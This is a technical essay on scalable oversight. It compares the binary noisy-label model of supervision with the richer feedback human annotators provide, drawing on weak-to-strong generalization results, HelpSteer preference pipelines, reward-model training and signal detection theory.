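# Mismatch between binary noisy-label models and real human oversight signals

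## The binary noisy-label model of oversight and what it predicts near chance

The binary noisy-label model is a simplified description of how people, or weaker AI systems, supervise a more capable AI system during training. It treats the supervisor as a source of right-or-wrong labels, each of which is correct with some fixed probability. This summarises the supervisor in one number and lets researchers apply many existing statistical results. The model predicts that labels become less informative as that number approaches one half, so a supervisor who is right 51% of the time provides almost no information per label. But human supervisors also compare, grade and criticise answers, and explain their reasoning. It is an open question how much of that feedback the model leaves out, and whether any of it stays useful when right-or-wrong accuracy is close to chance.

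Developers shape language models largely by rewarding answers that human evaluators rate highly, which works as long as the evaluators can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a future assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. No person could reliably check whether such code does what the user wanted or is safe to run. An overseer (here, the person or weaker model that judges a stronger model's outputs) would presumably still have an opinion about the code, but that opinion would be right less often.

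### Training on a weaker supervisor's judgments

Weak-to-strong training is the experimental stand-in for this predicament. Researchers take a small model as the overseer and a large one as the student, and train the student on the small model's judgments in the hope that it ends up better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues first trained the small model on correct labels. They then used it to label a fresh batch of examples, and trained the large model on those imperfect labels. For comparison they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling. Their score is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

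PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

with a test accuracy in each place. If the supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the PGR is 0.75. A student that merely copies its supervisor gets 0.

This hope has some basis. A large model that can write working code presumably already represents internally most of what it needs to tell working code from broken code, so the labels only have to indicate which of its existing skills the trainer wants, rather than teach it a new one.

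Much real training goes through a reward model, which is a model trained to predict human judgments, whose output then serves as a training score. Its usual raw material is the comparison, a judgment of which of two answers is better. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, set out the standard formula. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a number r(x, y), and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

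σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts r until the answers people chose score above the ones they rejected. In the weak-to-strong version a small reward model supplies the preferences instead of people, and it supplies them as probabilities.

Preference tuning trains a model to favour the chosen answer of a pair over the rejected one. Some developers do this with reinforcement learning. The model tries answers, a reward model scores them, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common algorithm, trains the model directly on the pairs, without a reward model.

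### The model and its arithmetic

The binary noisy-label model reduces oversight to judging one answer at a time, accepting it as right or rejecting it as wrong. Each verdict is correct with probability p = 1/2 + ε, independently of every other verdict and of anything about the answer except whether it is right. The amount ε is the overseer's edge. On a balanced question, where right and wrong answers are equally common, ε = 0 is equivalent to flipping a coin, and "near chance" means that ε is barely above zero. Communications engineers call this model the binary symmetric channel, a line that flips each transmitted bit with a fixed probability.

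How much does one verdict reveal? The natural measure is mutual information: how much, in bits, one variable reduces uncertainty about another. Before the verdict, a balanced right-or-wrong question carries one full bit of uncertainty. Afterwards the remaining uncertainty is the binary entropy

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

so each verdict conveys 1 − H(p) bits. A perfect overseer conveys one bit and a coin conveys none. Near one half, H is flat at its peak: its value there is 1, its slope is 0 and its second derivative is −4/ln 2. The first term that survives in the expansion is therefore the square,

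1 − H(1/2 + ε) ≈ (2/ln 2) ε² ≈ 2.89 ε²

and the number of labels needed for a given amount of information grows as 1/ε². Halve the edge and the labelling bill quadruples.

At p = 0.51, the edge ε is 0.01 and a verdict carries about 0.00029 bits, so obtaining one bit takes at least about 3,500 verdicts. Only clever coding across many questions approaches that minimum, and asking repeatedly about one item takes more. With n independent verdicts on an item, the number of correct ones has a mean of n/2 + nε and a standard deviation of about √n/2. For the majority to be right 95% of the time, nε must be 1.645 times the standard deviation, which gives n ≈ 0.68/ε², or about 6,800 verdicts.

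| Verdict accuracy p | Bits per verdict | Verdicts per bit | Verdicts on one item for a 95% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.53 | 1.9 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 0.19 | 5.3 | 9 |
| 0.60 | 0.029 | 34 | 65 |
| 0.55 | 0.0072 | 140 | 270 |
| 0.51 | 0.00029 | 3,500 | 6,800 |
| 0.501 | 0.0000029 | 350,000 | 680,000 |

Training fits one rule to the labels on many items, so a student can combine weak evidence from all of them instead of settling each item separately. The total number of labels needed still scales as 1/ε². Picking one rule out of a million candidates takes about 20 bits, which requires at least about 69,000 verdicts at p = 0.51, compared with about 690 at p = 0.6. With an edge of 0.001, the minimum exceeds six million. Collecting 69,000 machine-made labels is inexpensive, but collecting that many careful human judgments of very hard work is not.

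These calculations assume that the verdicts are independent. If all 6,800 come from one reviewer with one blind spot, they are closer to a single verdict repeated, and collecting more labels doesn't average out a systematic error (a mistake that recurs on the same kind of case).

A similar calculation exists for reinforcement learning, where the student writes several answers to a question, a checker marks each one right or wrong, and training makes the approved answers more likely. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what happens when the checker errs at random. Their central quantity is J, the share of correct answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. An overseer with the same accuracy p on both kinds of answer has J = 2p − 1 = 2ε. If b is the probability that the student gives a bad answer, then in their simplest case

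db/dt = −η (J/σ) b² (1 − b)²

where η is the learning rate and σ, in this formula, the standard deviation of the verdicts. Everything on the right except J is positive, so the sign of J decides the outcome. With any positive edge the bad answers die out, with none the student drifts, and with a negative edge the bad answers take over. Noise changes how long learning takes and leaves the destination alone, provided the student sometimes hits on a correct answer to begin with. If it never does, there is nothing to reinforce.

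The equation gives a delay proportional to 1/ε because it tracks only the average update. A real run samples a limited number of answers, so its updates also wander randomly. Over T updates, the useful drift grows in proportion to εT and the wandering in proportion to √T, so the drift exceeds the wandering only after roughly 1/ε² updates, as in the old rule.

Experiments broadly support the noisy-label model's predictions. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python programming with artificially corrupted rewards and found the predicted switch from learning to unlearning at J = 0. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checkers, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report a run in which the experimenters flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions. The trained model, Qwen2.5-7B, still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a mathematics test, compared with 75.85%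 with clean rewards, but it learned nothing when 50% were flipped.

The single number doesn't fully predict the outcome even here, where the errors are random by construction. Another model in the same survey, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed at 30% flips, although the theory predicts only slower learning. In the programming experiments, wrongly accepting bad answers did more harm than wrongly rejecting good ones at the same J. The final scores were 14.6 points and 16.0 points respectively, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) traces success under noisy or scarce rewards mainly to the model's state before reinforcement learning starts, in particular whether its written reasoning supports its answers. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the model being trained, which p does not describe. These runs also stay well short of the near-chance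 regime, since 40% flips still leave an edge of 0.1, ten times the edge in the worked example.

### Learning from a supervisor that is almost guessing

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, prove that a student trained only on a teacher's right-or-wrong labels can approach perfect accuracy even when the teacher's accuracy tends to one half as the problem grows.

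Their setting is a simplified model of fine-tuning. Each example is a long list of Gaussian random numbers, called features, which stand in for what a model has learned in pretraining. The true label is the sign of the example's component along one hidden direction. The teacher and student are both linear classifiers that fit their training labels exactly with the smallest possible coefficients. A small set of features, including the hidden direction, has larger variance than the rest, and the student's features emphasise this set more than the teacher's do. The teacher learns from n correctly labelled examples, then labels a larger set of m = n^u new examples, with u > 1, from which the student learns.

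Two phases come out. With enough weak labels the student's error goes to zero, and with too few it stays at one half, as bad as guessing. To state the threshold, let the student have n^D features, n^r of them favoured, and let each favoured feature have variance n^(D−κ), so that a large κ means the true direction stands out less. Let D_w and κ_w be the same quantities for the teacher. The student succeeds when

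u > κ_w − min{ 1 − r, D + 1 − 2κ }

and fails when u is smaller. The teacher is at chance when D_w + 1 < 2κ_w. With D = 3, r = 0.25 and κ = 1.5 for the student, and D_w = 2.5 and κ_w = 2 for the teacher, the teacher's labels look like guesses and the student succeeds once it has more than about n^1.25 of them. (The proof also needs an upper limit on the number of weak labels.)

Wu and Sahai's result comes from the student's features, not from the independence assumption of the binary noisy-label model. Their student can represent the teacher's mistaken rule perfectly and so could copy it, and they set independent label noise aside in a footnote as the easier case. Most of the teacher's error lies along directions that the student's features weight lightly, while the small correct component lies along one they weight heavily. The advantage disappears if teacher and student have identical features,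 so a model can't improve this way by training on its own labels.

For two classes, Wu and Sahai remark that replacing hard verdicts with the teacher's logits, the real-valued scores behind its decisions, changes only constants and not growth rates. With many classes, an ordinary label names the single correct class, so positive examples of any one class are rare. The labels are denser if the teacher instead gives a noisy yes or no for every class. Wu and Sahai argue that in some regimes a student can learn from these noisy dense labels when it would do no better than chance with the same number of perfectly correct single-class labels. They take this as support for using logits whenever they are available. In the yes-or-no case, though, the theorem favors the binary model, since hard labels near chance suffice given the right student and plenty of labels.

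It is hard to say how much of that carries over to language models. The proof assumes Gaussian features, two levels of variance and a true direction aligned with the favoured features. In Wu and Sahai's simulations with n = 50, the student improves gradually as weak labels accumulate, rather than in a sharp jump. They also expect a third phase under looser assumptions, in which the student imitates the teacher.

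### What the founding experiment used

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI started this line of work with models from the GPT-4 family whose pretraining compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. The models are old now, but the experimental design still shapes the field, so the kind of supervision it used matters.

The largest of the experiment's three parts comes close to the binary model. The team converted 22 language datasets, on topics including ethics, commonsense reasoning and sentiment, into binary classification tasks with roughly balanced classes. But the labels were soft, meaning the student was trained on the weak model's probability for each class rather than just a yes or no. These labels preserve the difference between 0.51 and 0.97, which would both become "yes" as hard labels. The second part, chess puzzles, asked for the best move, which isn't a binary question. The third used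 the comparison data behind ChatGPT's reward models.

Results differed sharply across the three kinds of task. On the language tasks, plain training on weak labels recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and often over half with the largest students. In chess, recovery was near zero with the smallest supervisors and above 40% when the two models were close in size. In reward modelling, it was usually about 10% and almost never above 20%. Adding a training term that rewards the student for confident predictions, even when they contradict the weak label, raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the widest gap between supervisor and student. In reward modelling, first training the student to generate the conversations, without the preferences, added 10 to 20 points.

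The task closest to how companies align models, a comparison task, generalised worst. The binary model gives no reason to expect this. Burns and colleagues list the difference between the language tasks and reward modelling among the things they could not explain.

The errors didn't fit the model either. Burns and colleagues note that their weak labels are much harder to deal with than uniform label noise, because whether a label is wrong depends on the example. More labels always help under independent noise, but unlimited weak labels would eventually teach the student to reproduce the supervisor, mistakes included, which would mean a PGR of zero. When the gap between the models was wide, test accuracy often began to fall before the student had gone through the data once.

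In the later *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues set nine AI agents to work on the problem, with a chat-preference dataset as the main target. Two people had already spent seven days tuning four methods that Anthropic, the company behind the project, describes as the most promising from prior research. They reached a PGR of 0.23, and the agents reached 0.97 in five more days. The agents could query the scoring server without limit, so 0.97 somewhat overstates their success, although the best method also carried over to mathematics and coding data. When the team tried another of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production-scale training, the gain was half a point, which was within the noise.

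The second method drops the fixed p and estimates how likely the weak teacher is to be wrong on each example, partly from the teacher's own confidence. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) similarly gives every weak label a trust score and discards the doubtful ones. The resulting students match and sometimes beat students trained on correct labels in world knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves bounds that tie the student's performance to the weak model's calibration as well as its accuracy. A calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it states 70% confidence, so calibration doesn't apply to a bare verdict, which includes no stated confidence.

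Le and colleagues found that student reward models trained on a weak teacher's preference labels can look successful on held-out data from the same source but transfer poorly to other preference datasets in the same broad category. In one harmlessness experiment, the student beat its teacher by 1.48 points on data from the same source but by only 0.52 points on a different dataset.

### The case for keeping the binary model

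One reason to keep the binary model despite these problems is that p can be measured by counting how often the overseer is right on a set of questions with trusted answers. The result means the same thing in chess, medicine and code review, and no comparable measure exists for the quality of a critique. PGR is a ratio of accuracy differences, and without some such measure Burns and colleagues could not have shown that reward modelling lagged behind.

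The stronger reason is that oversight has to end in a decision, such as whether to merge code or release a model. Leike, one of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment, starts from this in the talk *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) and describes the task as binary classification without access to the correct labels. Examples include judging whether a statement is true, which of two responses is better, and whether a human came to harm during a long series of actions by an AI agent. Under this framing, critiques and explanations matter only if they make the final judgment more accurate.

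Leike also proposes a way to measure accuracy where the truth is unknown, by deliberately inserting a flaw into a response. However good the original was, the altered version is very probably worse, so the pair has a usable label, though Leike concedes that making the flaws look natural is difficult. Leike also limits the analogy with small models. Humans differ from them, and in mid-2024 people hired to look at chatbot responses could usually still tell good from bad.

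I think this argument applies only to how oversight ends. We can infer little from a final yes or no about what should go into training before that point. A driving test is pass or fail, but hardly anyone would teach driving by giving learners only that result after each lesson. Leike's examples also mix judgments of single items with comparisons, which is harmless for measuring accuracy but less so for predicting how much a student will learn.

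### Accuracy as a measure of a supervisor's worth

Under the binary framing, with p measured carefully, the overseer with the higher p is the better one to learn from if errors are independent. Independent errors have no pattern for a student to pick up, so overseers differ only in their edge. *Accuracy Is Not Value*, a theoretical paper by Li and Cai (November 2026), shows that this ranking can fail once errors have structure.

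They work with numerical labels and squared error. A supervisor's label is the true value plus an error that may depend on the question. The student can represent only some patterns, and in the simplest case it keeps the part of the label that fits those patterns and loses the rest. The supervisor's error splits the same way, into a part the student inherits and a part it filters out. If e is the error and Pe the inherited part, the student's own error is

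A + ‖Pe‖²

where A is the error the student would make even with perfect labels. The supervisor's measured error is ‖e‖², the size of both parts together, and it doesn't reveal how they divide. Li and Cai construct two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, and the student ends up with an error of 3 in one and 6 in the other. In the first the student improves on its supervisors. In the second it does worse than they do, and standard accuracy checks would show no difference between the two sets of supervisors.

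Among simulated supervisors, the rank correlation between accuracy and value to the student was 0.70 when errors spread evenly in all directions and 0.34 when they had structure. More unlabelled data doesn't show which supervisor to trust. Li and Cai describe two situations that look identical without correct labels, but the same supervisor helps the student in one and harms it in the other. A limited number of correct labels can settle the choice. In their analysis, the number needed depends on how many supervisors there are and how noisy the labels are, not on how complicated the student is.

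The proofs cover squared error and students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels. This includes a linear layer trained on top of a frozen model but excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a whole network. Li and Cai ran only synthetic experiments and leave open whether the gap between accuracy and value is as wide for real supervisors. They also list a version for yes-or-no verdicts, which would need a different loss function, as an open problem.

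## What human overseers hand over, and what training pipelines keep

Every overseer in those calculations returns a number or a yes or no. AI developers ask more of the people they pay to judge model answers. HelpSteer, a series of open datasets from NVIDIA, is one of the best-documented examples. Its annotators write paragraphs of criticism, score each answer on five scales, rank the answers and explain the ranking. How much of this reaches the model depends on the training method, and the most common methods use very little of it.

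### One item in HelpSteer3

For *HelpSteer3*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected written feedback from more than 7,000 annotators in over 80 countries. Three to five annotators reviewed each task, which consisted of a user's prompt and two answers from different models. They wrote 50 to 250 words about each answer, beginning with a set phrase that rated it "not", "slightly", "partially", "mostly" or "perfectly" helpful. They could search the web but not use a language model.

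One prompt was just "Tourism marriage". The model answered with eight numbered points about destination weddings, followed by ten popular locations. The first annotator called the answer mostly helpful and praised the attempt to make sense of a vague prompt. The second also called it mostly helpful but found some of it generic and the point about "unique experiences" unnecessary. The third thought it was perfectly helpful.

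A different annotator then revised the answer to follow the feedback. The good edit deletes the point about unique experiences and leaves the rest unchanged. An edit that the team classed as bad also deletes a point about local economies and adds an unrequested paragraph about marrying legally at home first. If the same three reviewers had given only verdicts, all three would probably have accepted the answer without indicating which point to cut.

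The published example stops before the ranking, which *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes for the same collection of prompts and responses. Annotators choose one of six grades, from −3 (the first response is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and justify the choice in 10 to 50 words. They can reject both responses as invalid, but they can't declare a tie. If they consider two responses tied, the guidelines tell them to slightly prefer the shorter one.

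### What the pipeline discards

Wang and colleagues collect three to five grades for each pair and keep the three that agree most. They drop the pair if those three still differ by more than 2, and otherwise average them and round to the nearest whole number. A result of 0 means there is no clear winner. They publish the pairs that score 0 but don't train reward models on them.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which describes an earlier dataset from the same group, shows how much this filtering removes. It gives the example of a pair graded −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three grades, −1, 2 and 3, span 4 points, so the pair is dropped. A pair graded −1, −1 and 1 is also dropped, because its average of −1/3 rounds to 0. The rule against widely spread grades removed 10% of the pairs, and the rule against averages that round to 0 removed 22% of the rest, for a total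 of about 30%.

Agreement, measured with a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, rose from 0.489 for the raw grades to 0.843 after the first rule and 0.878 after the second. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, and the weighted version penalises large differences more than small ones. For HelpSteer3-Preference, kappa after filtering is 0.890.

That last number is a poor measure of how often people agree. Three annotators choosing grades at random would pass the first rule about 28% of the time, and five would always pass, because at least three of them will always favour the same response and three grades on the same side can't be more than 2 apart. The team uses the filter because its inspection of early feedback suggested that lone dissenters are usually mistaken. But when most reviewers can't follow the work, the dissenter may be the only one who found the bug.

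Training then removes more information, because the standard reward-model loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the annotators' choice, uses only the direction of the preference. HelpSteer2-Preference also tried multiplying this loss by the strength m, which is 1, 2 or 3, so that a stronger preference counts as if the pair appeared two or three times. On RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons, the reward model trained on direction alone scored 91.5%, and the one that also used strength scored 92.7%. The annotators' written reasons didn't help in the same experiments. A model trained to write them out before naming the winner scored 88.1%, compared with 90.0% for one trained only to name the winner. At least with these methods and fairly competent annotators, the single bit for direction contains most of what the reward model could use.

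Other companies besides NVIDIA collect such data. Wang and colleagues adopted the forced choice from earlier work at Anthropic and Meta, and in 2025 the HelpSteer3-Preference team noted that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. These companies clearly value the specialists' judgments, but their hiring doesn't show how much of each judgment they keep.

### Training methods ordered by what they keep

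*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) arranges training methods along a "compression spectrum" by how much of the original language they keep for training. Methods at the top keep whole critiques (text that says what is wrong with an answer or how to revise it). Each training example contains a task, a critique of a first attempt and a revised answer, and the model learns to produce the revision. HelpSteer3's editing model was trained this way on 14,461 original answers, with an average of 2.3 pieces of feedback for each.

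Self-improvement comes next. A model writes many attempts, a judge filters them, and the model trains on the ones that pass. Process supervision follows, in which annotators assess each step of a piece of reasoning, and training keeps a score for each step but not the wording. Preference tuning, which includes DPO and the standard reward model, ranks last because it reduces a judgment of two answers to a single number.

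The order is useful, but it ranks methods by how much language they keep, not by how much information the overseer provides. STaR, one of the self-improvement methods in the survey, trains a model on its own reasoning whenever the final answer is correct. The model writes all of this text, and the judge contributes one bit per attempt. Process supervision ranks lower, although it collects a judgment on every step, and Tayal and colleagues report that it does substantially better than judging only the outcome. They also warn that models trained on full critiques may learn to obey wrong ones. They consider it an open theoretical question how much useful signal each degree of compression loses.

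A one-bit label can also benefit from a critique that is not used in training. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, asked annotators to mark the passages they disliked in an answer and say why. The model that wrote the answer then fixed those passages one at a time, and each new version was labeled as preferred over the one before it. Training used only these preferences, but the critique had determined how the versions differed.

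The resulting 8-billion-parameter model reached an Elo rating of 1634 with human judges, against 1465 for a model trained on ordinary comparisons of two sampled answers. That gap implies a win rate of about 73% in direct contests. The advantage hardly depended on having more pairs, since the rating was still 1620 when both methods used 277 pairs. The test was small, with 263 human comparisons on 40 prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the win rate is 51% to 81%. Nobody checked that each rewrite was an improvement.

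### Six kinds of feedback, with and without noise

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) compared six kinds of feedback directly. The agents were simulated robots and vehicles rather than language models, so "behaviour" here means a short sequence of movements.

| Feedback | What the overseer supplies | What the reward model learns to do |
|---|---|---|
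| Rating | A score from 1 to 10 for one stretch of behaviour | Predict the score |
| Comparison | Which of two stretches is better | Score the better one higher |
| Demonstration | An example of good behaviour | Score it above random behaviour |
| Correction | An improved version of a given stretch | Score it above the original |
| Description | A score for a type of situation and action | Predict the score |
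| Descriptive preference | Which of two such types is better | Score the better type higher |

The researchers used ten environments: six with walking, running or swimming robots, one with a robot arm and three with motorway traffic. A program generated all the feedback from each environment's true reward and from expert agents. Each dataset had 10,000 stretches of up to 50 steps, or 10,000 groups of similar situations for the two descriptive kinds of feedback. The researchers trained reward models on five datasets for each environment, then trained new agents on those models' scores.

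Without errors, other kinds of feedback matched or beat comparisons in several environments. The two descriptive kinds usually did best, although demonstrations did best in the swimming task. In three environments, some kinds of feedback produced agents as good as the experts. In others, such as the swimming task and the four-legged "ant", agents did much worse than they would have with the true reward.

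For the noise experiments, Metz and colleagues added random errors to the underlying rewards and generated feedback from the noisy rewards. A comparison flipped only if the errors reversed the order of the two segments, so label accuracy depended on the pair, with flips more likely when the segments were close in quality. Earlier simulations had instead flipped a fixed 10% of labels, which is the binary noisy-label model with p = 0.9.

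Reward models trained on descriptions were the least affected by noise. As noise increased, those trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their correlation with the true reward. Those trained on demonstrations started with a lower correlation but lost less of it. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agent, particularly with corrections. Metz and colleagues suspect that the noise made the reward model put less weight on nearly identical pairs.

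A reward model's correlation with the true reward was a poor predictor of the agent's success. In the humanoid environment, agents came close to expert performance with reward models that correlated weakly with the true reward, and in the ant environment the reverse happened. These experimental results roughly parallel Li and Cai's theoretical point that ranking supervisors by accuracy can put them in the wrong order, although Metz and colleagues measured learned reward functions rather than overseers.

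I would not conclude that people should give descriptions instead of comparisons. Each simulated description is an average reward over a whole group of similar situations, and few people could supply such a number. Metz and colleagues say that descriptions are hard to collect. Comparisons also worked relatively well when feedback was scarce, whereas ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse. Combining all six kinds of feedback matched the best single kind in one environment and did no better than average in another. The noise scale doesn't translate into a verdict accuracy, so it is unclear which of these runs, if any, were near chance.

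### How often annotators agree, and how long they take

If two overseers each have an edge of ε and make independent errors, the binary noisy-label model predicts that they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)² = 1/2 + 2ε²

*TaP* (2025), which describes a system for generating preference data, reports human agreement of nearly 80% on 300 randomly chosen pairs and cites 60% to 75% for comparison. Under the formula, 80% agreement corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.89, and the cited range to accuracies between 0.72 and 0.85. Two overseers with p = 0.51 would agree on only 50.02% of pairs, so if they agreed on 80%, they would have to be making many of the same mistakes. This possibility matters particularly for AI judges, because language models in the same tests agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs.

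People don't always give the same judgment twice. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare answers to their own past ChatGPT queries, written with and without access to personal information. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again and preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% for answers they had first called "much better" and 58.6% for "slightly better", though with only 46 and 29 pairs, the difference could be due to chance. The researchers still built their reward model on the clear preferences alone, which left 291 of 821 judgments.

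People's accuracy on comparisons can be as low as chance. In a pilot for *AttuneBench* (2026), a benchmark of emotional intelligence, three annotators tried to predict other people's judgments in seven conversations. Their accuracy ranged from 50.0% to 72.2% on pairs of responses and from 74.4% to 81.4% on yes-or-no judgments. The sample is too small to show which format is easier.

CH-Wang and colleagues found that richer feedback took annotators only 9% longer. A plain comparison took 419 seconds, and a comparison with marked passages and reasons took 455. Most of the work is reading two long answers carefully, which a plain comparison also requires. Agreement on the comparisons was moderate, with a Fleiss kappa (a measure of agreement among several annotators) of 0.47. Agreement on the exact passages was negligible, partly because annotators didn't have to mark every fault, so two people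 could mark different ones and both be right.

The grading scale affects annotation time more when items are shorter. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports 45.2 seconds for a two-way preference and 52.8 for a five-point scale. Each format was given to a different group of five annotators, so differences between the annotators may explain some of the gap. In translation, *Contrastive ESA* (2026) reports that annotators spent less time per output when they saw two outputs side by side instead of one. Showing more than two did not reduce the time further, although three gave the best combination of speed and consistency.

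### Where the binary model departs from practice

The most obvious departure from the binary model is that overseers can give more than a yes-or-no verdict. Such a verdict carries at most one bit. A choice among six grades can carry up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and three to five such choices can carry up to 7.8 to 12.9 bits. Real annotators convey far less, because they make mistakes and largely repeat one another. Written feedback has no comparable limit. The second annotator, for example, identified both the fault and where to fix it in a remark about "unique experiences".

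Overseers also judge qualities other than correctness. A comparison can favour one of two correct answers, or one of two wrong ones, so it isn't just a noisy verdict on correctness. In HelpSteer3-Preference, 49.4% of the written reasons contain a word associated with correctness, and 49.5% contain one associated with clarity or coherence. The guidelines for programming tasks told annotators to consider comments and coding style as well as whether the code works. A reward model trained only on those programming preferences scored 54.8% on the coding part of JudgeBench, where only correctness counts. That is near chance for predicting which answer is right, but it doesn't mean the annotators were guessing, because they had been asked to consider style and comments too.

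Errors don't occur at a fixed rate. They depend on how far apart the answers are, as in the noise experiments of Metz and colleagues, and on irrelevant features such as length. Wang and colleagues tested a reward model trained on their English data. It picked the correct answer 84.6% of the time when both answers were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong answer was long. For a second model, trained on the multilingual data, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%. Different companies supplied the annotators for the two datasets, and the English annotators gave stronger grades, but the prompts also differed. A single error rate p therefore can't describe both models, or even one model on both kinds of pair.

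The binary noisy-label model describes what training receives much more accurately than what overseers provide. A pipeline that uses DPO or the standard reward-model loss passes on one bit per pair, whatever the annotators wrote. The earlier arithmetic applies to that bit, with p now the accuracy of the combined comparison instead of a single verdict. Combining several annotators barely changes the near-chance case. If each is right 51% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is right 51.5% of the time and a majority of five 51.9%. Because this limit comes from the pipeline, keeping more of the feedback could help even if no annotator became more accurate, provided the extra feedback is informative when the verdicts are not.

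## How feedback can be informative when verdicts are at chance

An overseer whose verdicts are right half the time may know nothing about the answers, or may know something that a yes-or-no verdict doesn't capture. Suppose a mathematician reviews proofs from an unfamiliar field and accepts every one. If half the proofs are wrong, the verdicts are 50% accurate. But the mathematician may have felt uneasy about most of the wrong proofs, and the identical verdicts don't record that unease.

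### What a verdict can lose

Let Y be the truth about an answer (right or wrong), S everything the overseer notices or suspects about it, and V the verdict. The overseer derives V from S, perhaps with some randomness, and has no other access to Y. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, then gives

I(Y; V) ≤ I(Y; S)

where I is mutual information. Processing S can destroy information about Y but can't create any. The left side can therefore be zero while the right side is substantial. Both sides can also be zero, so the inequality only shows that chance-level verdicts leave the question open. To settle it, someone has to measure another output of the overseer.

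The same limit applies to a critique, a score or a ranking, since the overseer derives these from S too. It applies again when a training pipeline converts a critique into a preference label. S has to include everything the overseer could draw on, because people don't always compare two answers by scoring each one first. Their comparison may use impressions that never arise when they judge one answer alone.

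Mutual information doesn't show how useful a signal is for a particular decision. In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) called one experiment more informative than another if it lets a statistician do at least as well in every decision problem. An "experiment" here is any observation whose probabilities depend on the truth, which includes an overseer's feedback.

Blackwell's ordering can also be defined in terms of garbling. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other by relabelling or adding noise, without looking at the truth again. A person who has the original signal can always garble it and act on the result, so the original is at least as good for every decision. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) explains that the converse also holds but is much harder to prove. If one signal is at least as good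 as another for every decision, the second must be a garbling of the first. Blackwell's 1951 paper proved this for two possible truths, which covers right-or-wrong questions.

Verdicts and critiques are both garblings of S, but neither has to be a garbling of the other. A critique that lists faults without recommending acceptance or rejection may be more useful than a verdict for revising an answer, but less useful for deciding whether to release it.

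A signal that carries more bits can still be less useful for a given purpose. Rauh and colleagues give an example that can be read as a review task. An answer is sound with probability 3/8, needs repair A with probability 3/8 and needs repair B with probability 1/4. Choosing the repair that an answer needs earns one point, and a sound answer earns nothing whichever repair is chosen. Two reviewers each make a one-word remark. The first reviewer's remark carries about 0.31 bits about the state of the answer, and the second's carries about 0.66. But the first reviewer's remarks, used optimally, earn 0.5 points per answer, while the second's earn 0.375. The second reviewer is better at recognising sound answers, but that earns no points in this task.

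### Sensitivity and threshold

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, explains one common way that verdicts lose information. It treats the overseer's evidence about an answer as a single number. Correct answers tend to produce higher numbers than wrong ones, but the two ranges overlap. The overseer accepts an answer if its number exceeds some threshold.

Accuracy then depends on two separate quantities. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average evidence for correct answers and for wrong ones, in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those averages. If H is the share of correct answers that the overseer accepts and F is the share of wrong answers that the overseer accepts, then

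d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [ z(H) + z(F) ]

where z converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve. A positive c means that the overseer is reluctant to accept.

An overseer with d′ = 1 and a threshold at the midpoint is right 69% of the time on a balanced set. If the threshold moves down by three standard deviations, the overseer accepts nearly everything and accuracy falls to 50.3%, even though the evidence separates right from wrong as well as before. Blackwell's *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953) showed that for two-way questions the ordering of experiments depends only on the two kinds of error. *Measuring Choice Difficulty* (2026) expresses this with the ROC curve, which plots H against F as the threshold moves. A signal whose curve is never below another's is at least as informative in Blackwell's sense. A set of verdicts gives only one point on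 the curve.

People can have usable evidence that they don't report. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* (Nartker, Firestone and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants judged which arm of a cross was longer. On the fourth trial a red line appeared unexpectedly at one side, and 28.6% of participants said afterwards that they had noticed nothing unusual. Of this group, 63.6% correctly answered which side the line had been on, compared with 50% by guessing. In a later experiment, 71% of people reported something unusual when there was an extra object and 7.2% when there was none, which gives a response bias of c = 0.45, a clear reluctance to say yes. Each person supplied only one critical trial, so these results describe the group, and some of its members may have seen nothing.

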